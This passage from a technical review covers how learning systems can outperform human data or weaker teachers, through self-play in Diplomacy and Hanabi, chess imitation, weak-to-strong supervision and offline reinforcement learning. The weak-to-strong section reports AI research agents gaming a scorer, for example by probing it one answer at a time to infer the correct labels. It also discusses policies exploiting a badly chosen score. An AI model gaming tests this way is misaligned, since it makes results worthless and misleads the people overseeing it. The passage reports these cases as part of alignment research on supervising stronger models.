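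Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which agent had played them. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to work with. One wrote that Diplodocus-Low made "some plays you would not expect from a human player" that were stronger than a person's, but another called the same agent very weak. Their comments described DORA as misjudging what people would do and picking too many fights. One expert also saw it make easily avoidable blunders when it was working alone, which suggests that unfamiliar conventions were not its only problem.

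### Drift during training

A program that starts from human play won't stay compatible with people if self-play then moves it away from how they play. Bakhtin and colleagues tracked several agents through training, measuring their scores against six human-like programs and how often they correctly predicted real players' orders. DORA and DNVI moved away from human play and did far worse than Diplodocus-High on both measures. Diplodocus-High improved its score substantially and still predicted human orders well.

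The DORA paper shows that further training can make an agent worse. Its best seven-player agent began with human data and used a fixed human imitator to propose actions during self-play. It scored 36.3% against six SearchBots after 50,000 training updates, but 28.4% after 300,000. When the developers let self-play change the proposals too, the score was 20.5% after 100,000 updates. The agent was presumably still getting better at playing copies of itself, which was all its training rewarded.

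Any similar drift did AlphaGo Master no harm, because its opponents at Go were not supposed to cooperate.

### Human-compatible play without human games

Later work also finds that conventions matter, but shows that an agent can sometimes learn to cooperate with people without imitating them. Much of this work uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other limited hints and try to reach a shared score of 25. A hint can mean more than its literal content if both players know the same convention.

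Hu and colleagues applied piKL to Hanabi in 2022 and tested it with people. Their agent did better than human experts when each played with a varied group of unfamiliar partners. Experts also scored higher with it than with an agent trained as a plain best response to a model that imitates humans.

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, found a case where human data helped less. They built test partners from more than 100,000 two-player human games and released only 1,858 of those games for others to train on. Without the full dataset, the best score was 21.04, from Off-Belief Learning, which uses no human games. A best response to an imitator trained on the small dataset scored 19.41, and self-play anchored to a similar imitator scored 12.76. With the full dataset, the best-response method scored 22.59. An anchor built from too little data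 may therefore be worse than none, at least if there is a good alternative.

Off-Belief Learning still restricts self-play by making the agent interpret past actions as if they came from a specified reference policy, which stops two copies of the agent from inventing a private code. In effect, it replaces closeness to human behavior with a limit on what actions can mean.

This restriction doesn't give an agent the conventions that people have agreed on. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) found that an Off-Belief agent averaged 19.70 with bots trained on human games, but only 5.19 with the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows written conventions that many human players use. Chirra and colleagues then had language models use those conventions to write programs that play Hanabi. Finally, they trained a neural network by self-play while encouraging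 it to choose the same actions as one of these programs.

| Policy | With a copy of itself | With bots trained on human games | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 24.48 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Program written by GPT-6 Astra | 21.53 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Self-play anchored to such programs | 24.28 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The first and third rows use the same basic training method. Adding the anchor lowered the score by 0.2 points with a copy of the same policy and raised it by 10 to 18 points with the other partners. The anchored policy also outscored the programs it was anchored to in every column. The anchor came from a page of rules rather than records of play, though a language model's training text contains a lot of human behavior, possibly including discussion of Hanabi. All the partners in this test were bots, so the result still needs checking with people.

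The amount of human data an anchor needs seems to depend on the task. In simulated driving, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports that 30 minutes to three hours of human driving, combined with 20 billion steps of self-play, was enough to improve coordination with simulated human drivers. Another approach, in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), is to block parts of a simulated environment so that the agent meets a wide range of imperfect partners. The paper reports that the agent then works well with people.

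### Better conventions that nobody uses yet

When an agent must cooperate with people, playing well includes being understandable to them, so anchoring the agent to human behavior can improve it by its designers' own standard. DORA's new style of play in seven-player Diplomacy worked among copies of DORA, but it was not an improvement for a single agent in a game with six people.

The same reasoning can miss improvements that require everyone to change. In the example of France and Germany, suppose that meeting in Holland is worth 1.5 points to each and meeting in Belgium is worth 1. If every German player chooses Belgium, a French player who supports Holland gets nothing. Holland becomes the better choice only once more than 40% of German players choose it. An anchor to current play keeps the agent on Belgium, but removing the anchor would not solve this problem, because an agent that maximized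 its score with current players would also choose Belgium.

Hanabi suggests that such improvements exist. Self-play agents average about 24.5 with copies of themselves, while the two-player human games that Dizdarević and colleagues released average 23.4, even though that sample contains no zero-score games. Part of this gap probably comes from people's mistakes, but part may come from the agents' better conventions. People could benefit from those conventions only by learning them together. Many Hanabi players already learn shared conventions from written guides, so they could, in principle, learn a better set found by a program in the same way.

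## Students that surpass weaker teachers: chess transcripts and weak labels

Diplodocus outscored nearly all the people it played, but it used search and self-play to improve on the human games it learned from. Models that only imitate, without search or self-play, sometimes beat every one of their teachers, mainly when the teachers make different mistakes. They can therefore exceed the imitation ceiling, the limit on performance expected from copying people who are themselves limited.

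### Chess models trained on weaker players

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on records of chess games from the website Lichess. Each model learned only to predict the next character of a record. Its training included no board, rules or player ratings, and no reward for winning. The researchers capped the players' ratings at 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for a third.

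Such a model plays by predicting how likely each next move is and then picking one. A setting called temperature controls this choice. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move as often as it predicts a player would. Lower temperatures favor the most likely moves, and at 0.001 the model almost always plays its top prediction.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model capped at 1500 did not surpass its cap. Zhang and colleagues rated the models through games against Stockfish, a conventional chess program, set to three strengths. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries. On such rating scales, a player rated 400 points above an opponent scores about 90% of the points, so the model capped at 1000 would easily beat anyone whose games it had learned from.

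### Why a vote removes some errors

This result requires a low temperature. Zhang and colleagues prove that at a temperature of 1, a perfect imitator can't beat its best teacher if all the teachers are equally represented in every position. The imitator plays a mixture of their moves, so it does only as well as they do on average. At a low temperature, it plays the most common move instead, which amounts to a vote among the teachers.

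Suppose three players face the same three positions, and each blunders in a different one but finds the best move in the other two. A model that imitates all three players gives the best move a probability of two-thirds in every position. At a temperature of 1 it does no better than the players, but at a low temperature it finds the best move every time.

If all three players fall into the same trap in a fourth position, the imitator gives the best move no probability, and changing the temperature can't help. If only two fall into it, a low temperature makes the imitator worse, because it goes from finding the best move a third of the time to never finding it. Voting removes errors that differ from player to player but preserves or strengthens those that most players share.

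A single player's games can be enough to train a model that surpasses that player, if the player's errors are random. When someone usually finds the best move but sometimes plays at random, the best move is the most common one over many games, so a low-temperature imitator will leave out the errors.

The chess results fit this explanation. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than five points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. Weak players often play sensibly until they blunder, so most of the benefit should come from the few positions where they blunder.

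Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model capped at 1500 failed because its training games were less varied. In positions common enough to compare, players' choices varied less as the cap rose. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random slips, while a 1500 player's weaknesses may be more systematic. This explanation is plausible, but the two successful models both stopped near 1500, so a network of this size, playing without a board, may also be unable to play much above that level.

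When language models share errors, a majority vote can fail to remove them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

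### Three ways to outdo the sources

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways an imitator can surpass its sources, each requiring a different kind of variety in the data. To test these, the researchers invented a large collection of facts about fictional people and places. Simulated experts, each with partial knowledge, generated sentences about these facts, and the researchers trained language models on those sentences.

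*Denoising* is the vote just described, and it works only when the experts make different errors. In one test, each expert had about a fifth of the facts right and random errors in the rest. With 100 such experts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0. At a temperature of 1, it did only about as well as a single expert. The correct answer could win with only about 20 votes because the other 80 experts were split among many wrong answers.

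*Selection* can work even when most people share a misconception, if those who know a subject write about it more than others do. Abreu and colleagues varied how strongly their experts kept to what they knew. An expert who is right about 90% of a subject writes about it nine times as often as one who is right about 10% at the strongest setting, and about 3.3 times as often at the weakest they tested. Accuracy rose the more closely experts kept to what they knew. With enough experts, it came close to 100% even when each knew only 1% of the facts.

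*Generalization* means answering questions that no source could answer. For example, if one expert knows which country a person comes from and another knows that country's currency, naming the currency used in the person's country requires both facts. To generalize this way, a model needs training data with varied examples of facts being combined. After training on 80,000 combinations that individual experts knew, a model answered 34% of questions that required facts from different experts, compared with 20% for simple guessing rules. More varied wording of the single facts raised this to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it above 60%. The models had learned nearly all the single facts, so the difficulty was in combining them.

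Abreu and colleagues mention a further possibility, "skill discovery," which their framework does not cover.

### Learning from a weaker model's labels

The chess models learned everything they knew about the game from weaker players' records. A large language model learns a great deal from general text before anyone teaches it a particular task, so its teacher may only need to indicate which task to do.

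Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. To study how people might supervise models more capable than themselves, they used a small model in place of the people. They trained the small model on correct answers to a task, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers and treated its performance as the ceiling.

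Their main measure is the performance gap recovered:

(student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between teacher and ceiling, or 0.5. A recovered fraction of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a fraction of 1 means the teacher's mistakes did not lower the student's score.

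The students were models from the GPT-4 family, and they nearly always beat their teachers, but by very different amounts.

| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | Best improvement found |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Above 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80% with the weakest teacher, using a confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | From near zero with the weakest teachers to above 40% when teacher and student were close | A chain of students of increasing size, each teaching the next |
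| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | 10 to 20 points more after extra training on the text of the answers |

Results were weakest on the last task, which matters most for chat models because developers use such predictions as the reward. In chess, labels from very weak teachers suppressed ability that some large students already had, so these students did worse than the same models without any puzzle training.

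### Letting the student disagree

The confidence loss in the table changes what the student is trained to match. On a yes-or-no question, plain training pushes the student toward the teacher's probability of "yes." The confidence loss pushes it toward a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × teacher's probability + α × student's own answer

The student's own answer counts as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no," with weight α. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 70% and the student leans toward "no." With α = 0.75, the value used for the largest students, the target for "yes" is 0.25 × 0.7, or 17.5%, so training makes the student more confident in its disagreement. Even if the teacher were certain of "yes," the target would be only 25%. Burns and colleagues raised α gradually from 0 over the first fifth of training, so the teacher's labels have the most influence at the start.

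For the largest student and the weakest teacher, the method raised the median share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student agreed with its teacher less often, mainly because it copied fewer mistakes. The method slightly hurt smaller students, which had less knowledge of their own. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect that more confident predictions can help.

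The confidence loss is designed to let the student depart from the training labels, but it works differently from lowering β. A lower β weakens the KL penalty, so a policy can move toward anything that earns a high reward, including an exploit. The confidence loss moves the student only toward answers it already favored, which adds no incentive to exploit a score but also reinforces any mistakes the student had before training.

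### When students copy their teachers' errors

How much a student gains depends on the kind of errors in its labels, not only on how many there are. Burns and colleagues made sets of labels that were equally accurate but contained different errors. The student became much more accurate than its labels when the errors were random and therefore unpredictable, but it improved little when it could easily reproduce the teacher's errors. In the most extreme test, they wrote the teacher's answer into each question so that the student could copy it. The fraction of the gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss.

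The results may not carry over to human teachers. In the main experiments, the larger students copied fewer of the small models' mistakes than the smaller students did. But language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and Burns and colleagues warn that future models may be very good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes.

More training can also turn a good student into a copy of its teacher. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the labels once. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) found a similar pattern in a mathematical model, where the student corrected its teacher's labels early in training but could get worse later. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studied simple linear models in which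 the student has no advantage in size. The student beats its teacher only with an intermediate number of labels, because it learns too little from too few and can reproduce the teacher's noise if it gets too many. The paper cites experiments by Busbridge and colleagues in which additional labels eventually drove the gain toward zero in language models too. However, more labels help in a version of the theory where the student's size is the tighter limit.

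The most direct evidence that students draw on their own knowledge comes from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They trained 12 pairs of openly available models on 15 language tasks. The students started at 75.1% on average. Their teachers were smaller but already trained on the tasks, and scored 4.1 points higher. Training on the teachers' labels raised the students' scores by 7.4 points, compared with 11.2 points for training on correct answers. On these averages, the students trained on teacher labels finished 3.3 points above their teachers, which is about 46% of the gap between the teachers and the students trained on correct answers.

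Goel and colleagues then looked at questions that the teacher got wrong but a student trained on correct answers got right. Students trained on the teacher's labels answered 71.9% of these correctly, so they had not simply absorbed the teacher's mistakes. They also learned some of what the teacher knew, correctly answering 42.2% of the questions that only the teacher got right, although some of these answers were probably lucky guesses.

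Students gained more when their errors before training differed from the teacher's. The correlation between error similarity and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap between teacher and student, so part of the pattern has another cause. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows mathematically why the most accurate teacher is not always the best one. A student inherits only the errors it can represent, so a less accurate teacher may do less harm if the student can't represent most of that teacher's errors.

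Across 130 language models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. If models' mistakes keep becoming more alike, a model will have less to gain from another model's labels.

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that in a simplified network, the student's error can shrink as the square of the teacher's. If the teacher's error falls tenfold, the student's can then fall a hundredfold. The paper also identifies conditions under which the student doesn't improve on its teacher at all.

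The strongest objection concerns what the teacher can't represent. Random errors tend to cancel out, but the errors caused by such a gap are consistent. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that, in a linear model, the gap immediately limits the student, which matches the teacher by giving up information it could have learned. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, reach a similar conclusion for a nonlinear model, where the student improves at first and then stalls at a level that depends on the teacher's systematic bias.

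Yao and colleagues also tested hundreds of versions of two families of language models, saved at different points in their initial training. Only the later versions surpassed their weak teachers. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found a related pattern in reasoning. Qwen models, whose earlier training suited mathematics and science, learned well from weak supervision in those fields but failed on problems about graphs. Llama models failed in all three areas. A weak teacher seems to help mainly when the student already has much of the relevant knowledge.

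### Finding the labels to ignore

Since some labels do harm, a student should benefit from giving less weight to the doubtful ones. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had nine AI agents search for such methods. The agents, copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, proposed ideas and ran experiments on a pair of small models. The models had to predict which chatbot answer people prefer, the task on which plain training had done worst in Burns and colleagues' experiments. Two of the human researchers had recovered 0.23 of the gap after seven days of tuning earlier methods, while the agents recovered 0.97 after five days.

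One of their methods, which scored 0.93, looks for a pattern inside the student that separates better answers from worse ones, without using labels. An example counts fully in training when this pattern and the teacher agree, and very little when they disagree. Another method, which scored 0.78, estimates how reliable the teacher is on each example and relies on the student's predictions where the teacher seems unreliable.

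The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so 0.97 partly reflects choosing whatever scored best on the test. Some also found exploits, such as changing one answer at a time to infer the correct label from the score. The researchers therefore tried the best method on tasks the agents had not used to develop it. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, where the best human-tuned method recovered about half as much.

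The results did not carry over when Wen and colleagues applied the method based on the teacher's reliability to Claude Sonnet 4, a large commercial model. The improvement was only half a point, which could be chance. The untrained model's preferences between answers were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect the model had knowledge they failed to draw out, since they tried only one simple way of asking for its preference. Either way, the method needs a usable judgment from the student to compare with the teacher's.

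### What imitation cannot supply

A student model can outperform its teacher by using what it learned before it saw the teacher's labels. Burns and colleagues tested this with image models that had learned from unlabeled pictures. They trained one to name objects using labels from a weak classifier that was 56.6% accurate. The student reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% when trained on correct labels. From the unlabeled pictures, it had already learned regularities that made the task easier.

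However, even a perfect score in these experiments would not show that a student had discovered anything. It would mean only that the student did as well with weak labels as it does with correct ones. In a separate test, Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles. The models improved on average, but on hard puzzles they did no better than before and sometimes slightly worse.

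Similarly, Zhang and colleagues say they have no evidence that their chess models can devise solutions that a human expert could not. Low-temperature imitation is especially bad at finding rare good moves, such as AlphaGo's move 37, because the model nearly always plays the most likely move.

Combining what different people know can still produce something new. If drivers in one town used trolleys to move furniture and drivers in another walked between nearby addresses, a model that learned from both might suggest delivering a block's parcels on foot with a trolley. Abreu and colleagues' results suggest that models can combine knowledge this way, though much less reliably than they learn single facts.

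To prefer the trolley round, however, the model would need evidence that it works. AlphaGo Zero got such evidence from the results of its games, but an imitator learns only how often people do something. If one driver in a thousand used a trolley and one in a thousand scanned the whole van at eight in the morning, low-temperature imitation would leave out both.

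## Offline reinforcement learning: choosing actions from a fixed log

An imitator learns what people did, but a log may also record how well each action turned out. In offline reinforcement learning, a program gets a fixed set of recorded situations, actions and rewards, and must choose a policy without trying any actions itself. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) lists clinical trials, online education and recommendation systems among the possible uses. Patients and students are hard to simulate accurately, and experimenting on them can do harm.

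Recorded outcomes let a program outperform the people in the log. If drivers took a good route and a bad one equally often, the program can compare the results and always take the good one. The program has difficulty with actions that appear rarely or never in the log.

### Why rarely tried actions look too good

The obvious method is to average the recorded rewards for each action and choose the action with the highest average. Each average is as likely to be too high as too low, but choosing the highest favors actions whose recorded rewards were high by luck, and luck affects an average most when the action has few records. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this effect spurious correlation.

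Suppose one action succeeds 60% of the time and has 1,000 records, while 100 others succeed 50% of the time and have four records each. Each of the 100 has a one-in-16 chance of succeeding in all four records, so the chance that at least one does is 99.8%. The program will almost certainly choose one of the 100, despite ample evidence for a better action.

The problem grows in tasks with many steps. Programs usually estimate an action's value by adding its immediate reward to the estimated value of the best action available next. If the estimate for one rarely recorded action is too high, the error spreads back to every action that leads to it.

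Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, give a general bound on this loss. Write f(x) for the true value of a choice, g(x) for its estimate and x\* for the best choice. The choice with the highest estimate falls short of x\* by at most

min over x of { [f(x\*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − g(x)] } + max over x of [g(x) − f(x)]

The first part is small if the estimate for at least one good choice isn't far too low. The second part is the largest overestimate of any choice, so a single bad overestimate can make it large. Deliberately low estimates therefore tend to do less damage than high ones. Buckman and colleagues argue that most real tasks come close to the worst case, because bad policies vastly outnumber good ones and the data contain little information about most of them.

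### An example with three arms

Pessimism replaces each average with the low end of a confidence interval, known as a lower confidence bound. For rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average of n independent rewards lies within

√( log(2/δ) / 2n )

of the true mean. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and this margin is about 1.36/√n. The table applies it to three options, which researchers call arms after the levers of slot machines.

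| Arm | Tries | Average reward | Margin | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| B | 4 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| C | 0 | none | none | 0 |

A program that chooses the arm with the highest average picks B, and a pessimistic one picks A. If B kept its average of 0.90, 16 tries would raise its pessimistic score above A's. Arm C's pessimistic score is the lowest possible reward because the log contains no data on it. The pessimistic program therefore picks A whether C is worth 0 or 1, and if C is worth 1, it earns about 0.4 less per decision than it would by picking C.

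### What pessimism guarantees

If every confidence interval contains its arm's true mean, the chosen arm's true mean is at least its pessimistic score. That score is at least as high as any other arm's, and no arm's score is more than two margins below its true mean. The chosen arm's true mean is therefore below any other arm's by at most twice that other arm's margin. If A were the best arm, choosing another would lose at most 0.086 in mean reward. If B were the best arm, the limit would be 1.36, which guarantees nothing because rewards only go up to 1.

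Jin and colleagues prove a similar result for tasks with many steps. The loss is at most twice the total uncertainty along the best policy's path, so gaps in the records of other paths don't raise this limit. A pessimistic program can therefore far outperform the people in the log when they usually chose badly, as long as they took the best actions often enough to leave good evidence.

*Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback* (Gabbianelli, Papini and Neu, 2022) measures this with a coverage ratio. For a policy that always takes one action, the ratio is 1 divided by that action's share of the log. It is about 1 for arm A, 251 for arm B and infinite for arm C. The estimation error grows with the square root of the ratio, so B's value is about 16 times as uncertain as A's.

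No method can improve on this guarantee in general. Jin and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm, some problem and log make its expected loss at least a fixed fraction of the same uncertainty. Their upper and lower limits on the loss differ only by factors that depend mainly on the number of steps and the number of features used to describe actions.

*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) shows that choosing by the plain average, or even by the high end of the interval, is, like pessimism, nearly optimal if one looks only at the worst case over all problems. Each rule still does badly on some problems, as pessimism does if C is worth 1 and optimism does if C is worth 0.

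Pessimism has the advantage when the log covers the best action well. In Liu's example, the KL penalty is weak and one decision has many rarely seen actions. A program that takes its estimates at face value can then lose a constant fraction of the achievable reward, while the pessimistic version avoids this loss. The case for pessimism therefore depends on how likely the log is to include the best action.

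### When the log never contains an action

*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* gives a short proof that some losses are unavoidable. Suppose there are two actions, and the log contains only the first, which is worth 0. The second is worth 1 in one world and 0 in another. Both worlds produce the same log, so no algorithm can tell them apart, however many records it has.

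With the paper's penalty, which takes the divergence in the same direction as imitation, the best policy still differs between the two worlds at a strength of 0.5. It takes the unlogged action half the time in the first world and never in the second. At a strength of 1 or more, the best policy never takes that action in either world, because the penalty outweighs any possible gain. A strong penalty thus makes the problem solvable by changing which policy counts as best, but the action's value remains unknown.

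In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2025) states the general rule that consistent improvement is impossible without coverage of the target policy, unless one makes further assumptions. The loss on arm C is therefore due to the log. A less cautious program might choose C, but only by guessing.

### What shared structure can add

The proof assumes that nothing links one action's value to another's. In practice, actions often share features, so records of some actions can be evidence about others.

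Suppose the parcel company has 1,000 records of each of three working methods. Driving from door to door averages 0.50, walking between doors averages 0.55, and driving with a trolley for heavy parcels averages 0.60. If walking and the trolley each add a fixed amount, walking with a trolley should average 0.55 + 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.65. The combined error from the three averages gives a margin of about 0.074, so the pessimistic score for walking with a trolley is 0.576, compared with 0.557 for the best recorded method. The pessimistic program would therefore choose walking with a trolley, even though no driver had ever used that method.

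This is possible because we assume that the effects add up. If stairs make a trolley a nuisance on foot, the true average might be 0.40, and nothing in the records of the other three methods would show this. Steier cautions that features taken from an arbitrary deep network can violate the assumptions behind such guarantees and produce misleading confidence. Jiang and Xie add that in tasks with many steps, being able to represent the true value function is often not enough.

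Shared structure can also lead a model to an exploit. If some drivers raised their hourly count by scanning a few parcels a minute early, a simple model might correctly predict that scanning every parcel in the van at eight in the morning would produce the highest score.

A learned world model, which predicts what happens after each action, is another source of structure, but it doesn't remove the need for caution. Buckman and colleagues analyze methods without pessimism that estimate the environment from the log and plan as though the estimate were exact. These methods overestimate values even when the environment is simple enough to list in a table.

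*ASTRO* (2025) uses a world model more narrowly, to connect recorded paths. It picks a reachable target on another path, generates actions that should lead there, and adjusts them when the model predicts they would miss. The paper reports substantial gains on OGBench, a difficult set of offline tasks. Such a model can fill gaps between recorded situations, but its predictions for new actions still depend on how similar recorded actions turned out.

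### Conservative Q-learning

Counting records is easy with three arms, but a robot's camera may never see exactly the same image twice. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced a method that needs no counts. It trains a network to estimate Q, the total reward expected from taking an action and then following a given policy. *Beyond Shallow Behavior* (2025) writes the training loss as

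prediction error + α × (average Q of actions drawn from μ − average Q of recorded actions)

Here α sets the strength of the penalty, and μ is a distribution over actions. In the 2020 paper's main version, μ approximates the policy that would do best according to the current scores. Training therefore lowers the scores of high-scoring actions and raises those of actions in the log. The two effects largely cancel for a high-scoring action that appears often in the log.

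The three arms show how this works. Suppose the program keeps a separate score for each arm, μ gives all three equal probability, and the prediction error is half the average squared error. Minimizing the loss then gives

Q = average reward − α × (μ / share of the log − 1)

With α = 0.01, A scores 0.61 and B scores 0.07. With α = 0.001, B scores 0.82, higher than A, so the penalty is too weak to correct the overestimate. B overtakes A when α falls below about 0.0036. C has no recorded rewards to counter the penalty, so training lowers its score without limit. In a neural network, C's score also depends on similar actions, so the outcome is less extreme and harder to predict.

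Arm A's score ends up slightly above its average reward. The method's guarantee allows this because it limits the estimated value of the policy as a whole, not each arm's score. When μ matches the policy being evaluated, the penalty can make the policy's estimated value a lower bound on its true value.

A strong penalty can also make the program undervalue good actions. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) aims to reduce this problem by updating each estimate from several consecutive recorded steps instead of one. This keeps the estimates closer to the value of the logged behavior. Kim and Oh prove that the resulting policy does at least as well as the logged one, and report that their method consistently beats one-step methods on D4RL, a standard benchmark for offline learning.

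### Joining parts of different records

Even without shared features or a world model, an offline program can produce a sequence of actions that nobody in the log performed. *DaCe-DT* (2026) illustrates the simplest case with two records, one that starts well and ends badly and one that starts badly and ends well. For example, one driver might deliver 60 parcels on Monday morning and 30 that afternoon, while another delivers 35 on Tuesday morning and 55 that afternoon. If both drivers are in the same situation at noon, repeating Monday's morning actions and then Tuesday's afternoon actions would deliver 115 parcels, compared with 90 on each recorded day.

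Methods that estimate values can find this combination by working backward. The best recorded afternoon from the noon situation is worth 55, so Monday's morning is worth 60 + 55 = 115. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with the Decision Transformer, which imitates recorded sequences given a target reward. No recorded day reached 115, so the model has no complete example to imitate and may not produce the combination reliably.

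Joining matters more in longer tasks. If a schedule requires 20 decisions with five options each, a random schedule has about a one-in-95-trillion chance of matching a particular best one. But 1,000 random schedules would include each option at each step about 200 times. If an option's value didn't depend on earlier choices, that would be plenty of evidence for estimating it. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) uses this kind of reasoning to explain how a program can learn good scheduling from random solutions.

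The paper also describes a log with the opposite weakness, produced by a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies good solutions. Its schedules were high-quality but all rather similar. If a useful alternative is missing from such a log, conservative training has no evidence for assigning it a high value. A program can therefore learn things from poor but varied schedules that it cannot learn from good but similar ones.

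*QHyer* (2026) gives a visual example from D4RL's AntMaze-Medium task, in which a simulated four-legged robot must cross a maze. Different policies collected the data in different regions, so reaching the goal requires parts of several records. Implicit Q-learning, a value-based method, reached the goal by joining these parts. The example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often the method succeeds.

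Joining could produce the trolley round if drivers had separately recorded every step of it in situations that connect. It could also produce an exploit. If a few drivers had each scanned one parcel early, a value-based method might learn to scan them all early, and more records of early scans would reduce its uncertainty about doing so. Pessimism addresses uncertainty about the score, so it doesn't protect against a score that measures the wrong thing.

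### Penalties for leaving familiar behavior

Many offline methods penalize distance from the logged policy instead of uncertainty. Both penalties discourage rare actions, but only the uncertainty penalty shrinks as the log grows. Suppose drivers take a better route on 1% of days. After 10,000 days, the log has 100 records of that route and the margin is 0.136. After a million days, it has 10,000 records and the margin is 0.014, so an uncertainty penalty has almost disappeared. A penalty for departing from the drivers' habits is unchanged, because they still take the route on only 1% of days.

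Buckman and colleagues show that a method of the second kind may miss the best policy even with unlimited data, and that a strong enough penalty reduces it to pure imitation. Their analysis uses a distance other than the KL divergence, but a KL penalty of fixed strength also doesn't weaken as evidence accumulates.

An anchor can be most restrictive exactly where it is least reliable. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied simulated robots that first imitated experts and then learned from their own trials, with a KL penalty toward the imitation policy. For each situation, that policy gave an average action and a spread around it. The KL penalty then includes the term

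(difference between the two policies' average actions)² / (2 × reference spread²)

If the averages differ by 0.5 and the reference has a spread of 0.5, this term is 0.5. With a spread of 0.01, it is 1,250.

Rudner and colleagues found that the spread of the imitation network's predicted actions fell to almost zero in situations far from the demonstrations. The network was therefore most confident where it had no examples, so the penalty pulled the robot strongly toward actions that were often poor. This made learning slow and unstable and the final policies worse. Weakening the penalty everywhere would not fix this, because it would weaken the useful guidance near the demonstrations by the same factor. Setting a minimum spread prevents the extreme values, but the penalty still pulls the robot toward bad actions in unfamiliar situations.

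The solution was to base the reference policy on a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. This loosened the anchor in unfamiliar situations. With this change, KL-regularized learning significantly outperformed the leading methods on a range of simulated walking and hand-manipulation tasks. The original anchor had been preventing improvement.

### When new trials are possible

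Jin and colleagues point out that the pessimistic penalty is the usual exploration bonus with its sign reversed. A program that can try actions adds the margin to the average instead of subtracting it, much as AlphaGo Zero's search gave a bonus to moves it had explored little. Arm A then scores 0.64, while B and C get the maximum of 1, so the program tries B and C first.

A modest number of trials can settle the question the log left open. If C averaged 0.8, its pessimistic score would rise above A's after 32 tries. Jiang and Xie note that companies often build a little random choice into their systems so that later logs will be more useful. If 1% of 10,000 decisions were random among the three arms, C would get about 33 tries. Even if B and C were worthless, the random choices would lose only about 40 points out of 6,000. That loss is small when choosing a delivery route, but it might be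 unacceptable when choosing a medical treatment.

Training on the log first can prevent many bad trials, but the program must then revise its scores. If conservative Q-learning has pushed C's score far down, a program that always chooses the action with the highest score will never try C, even when it is free to. Kim and Oh present their less pessimistic method as also useful for this move from offline to online learning.

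## Chat models trained on human preferences

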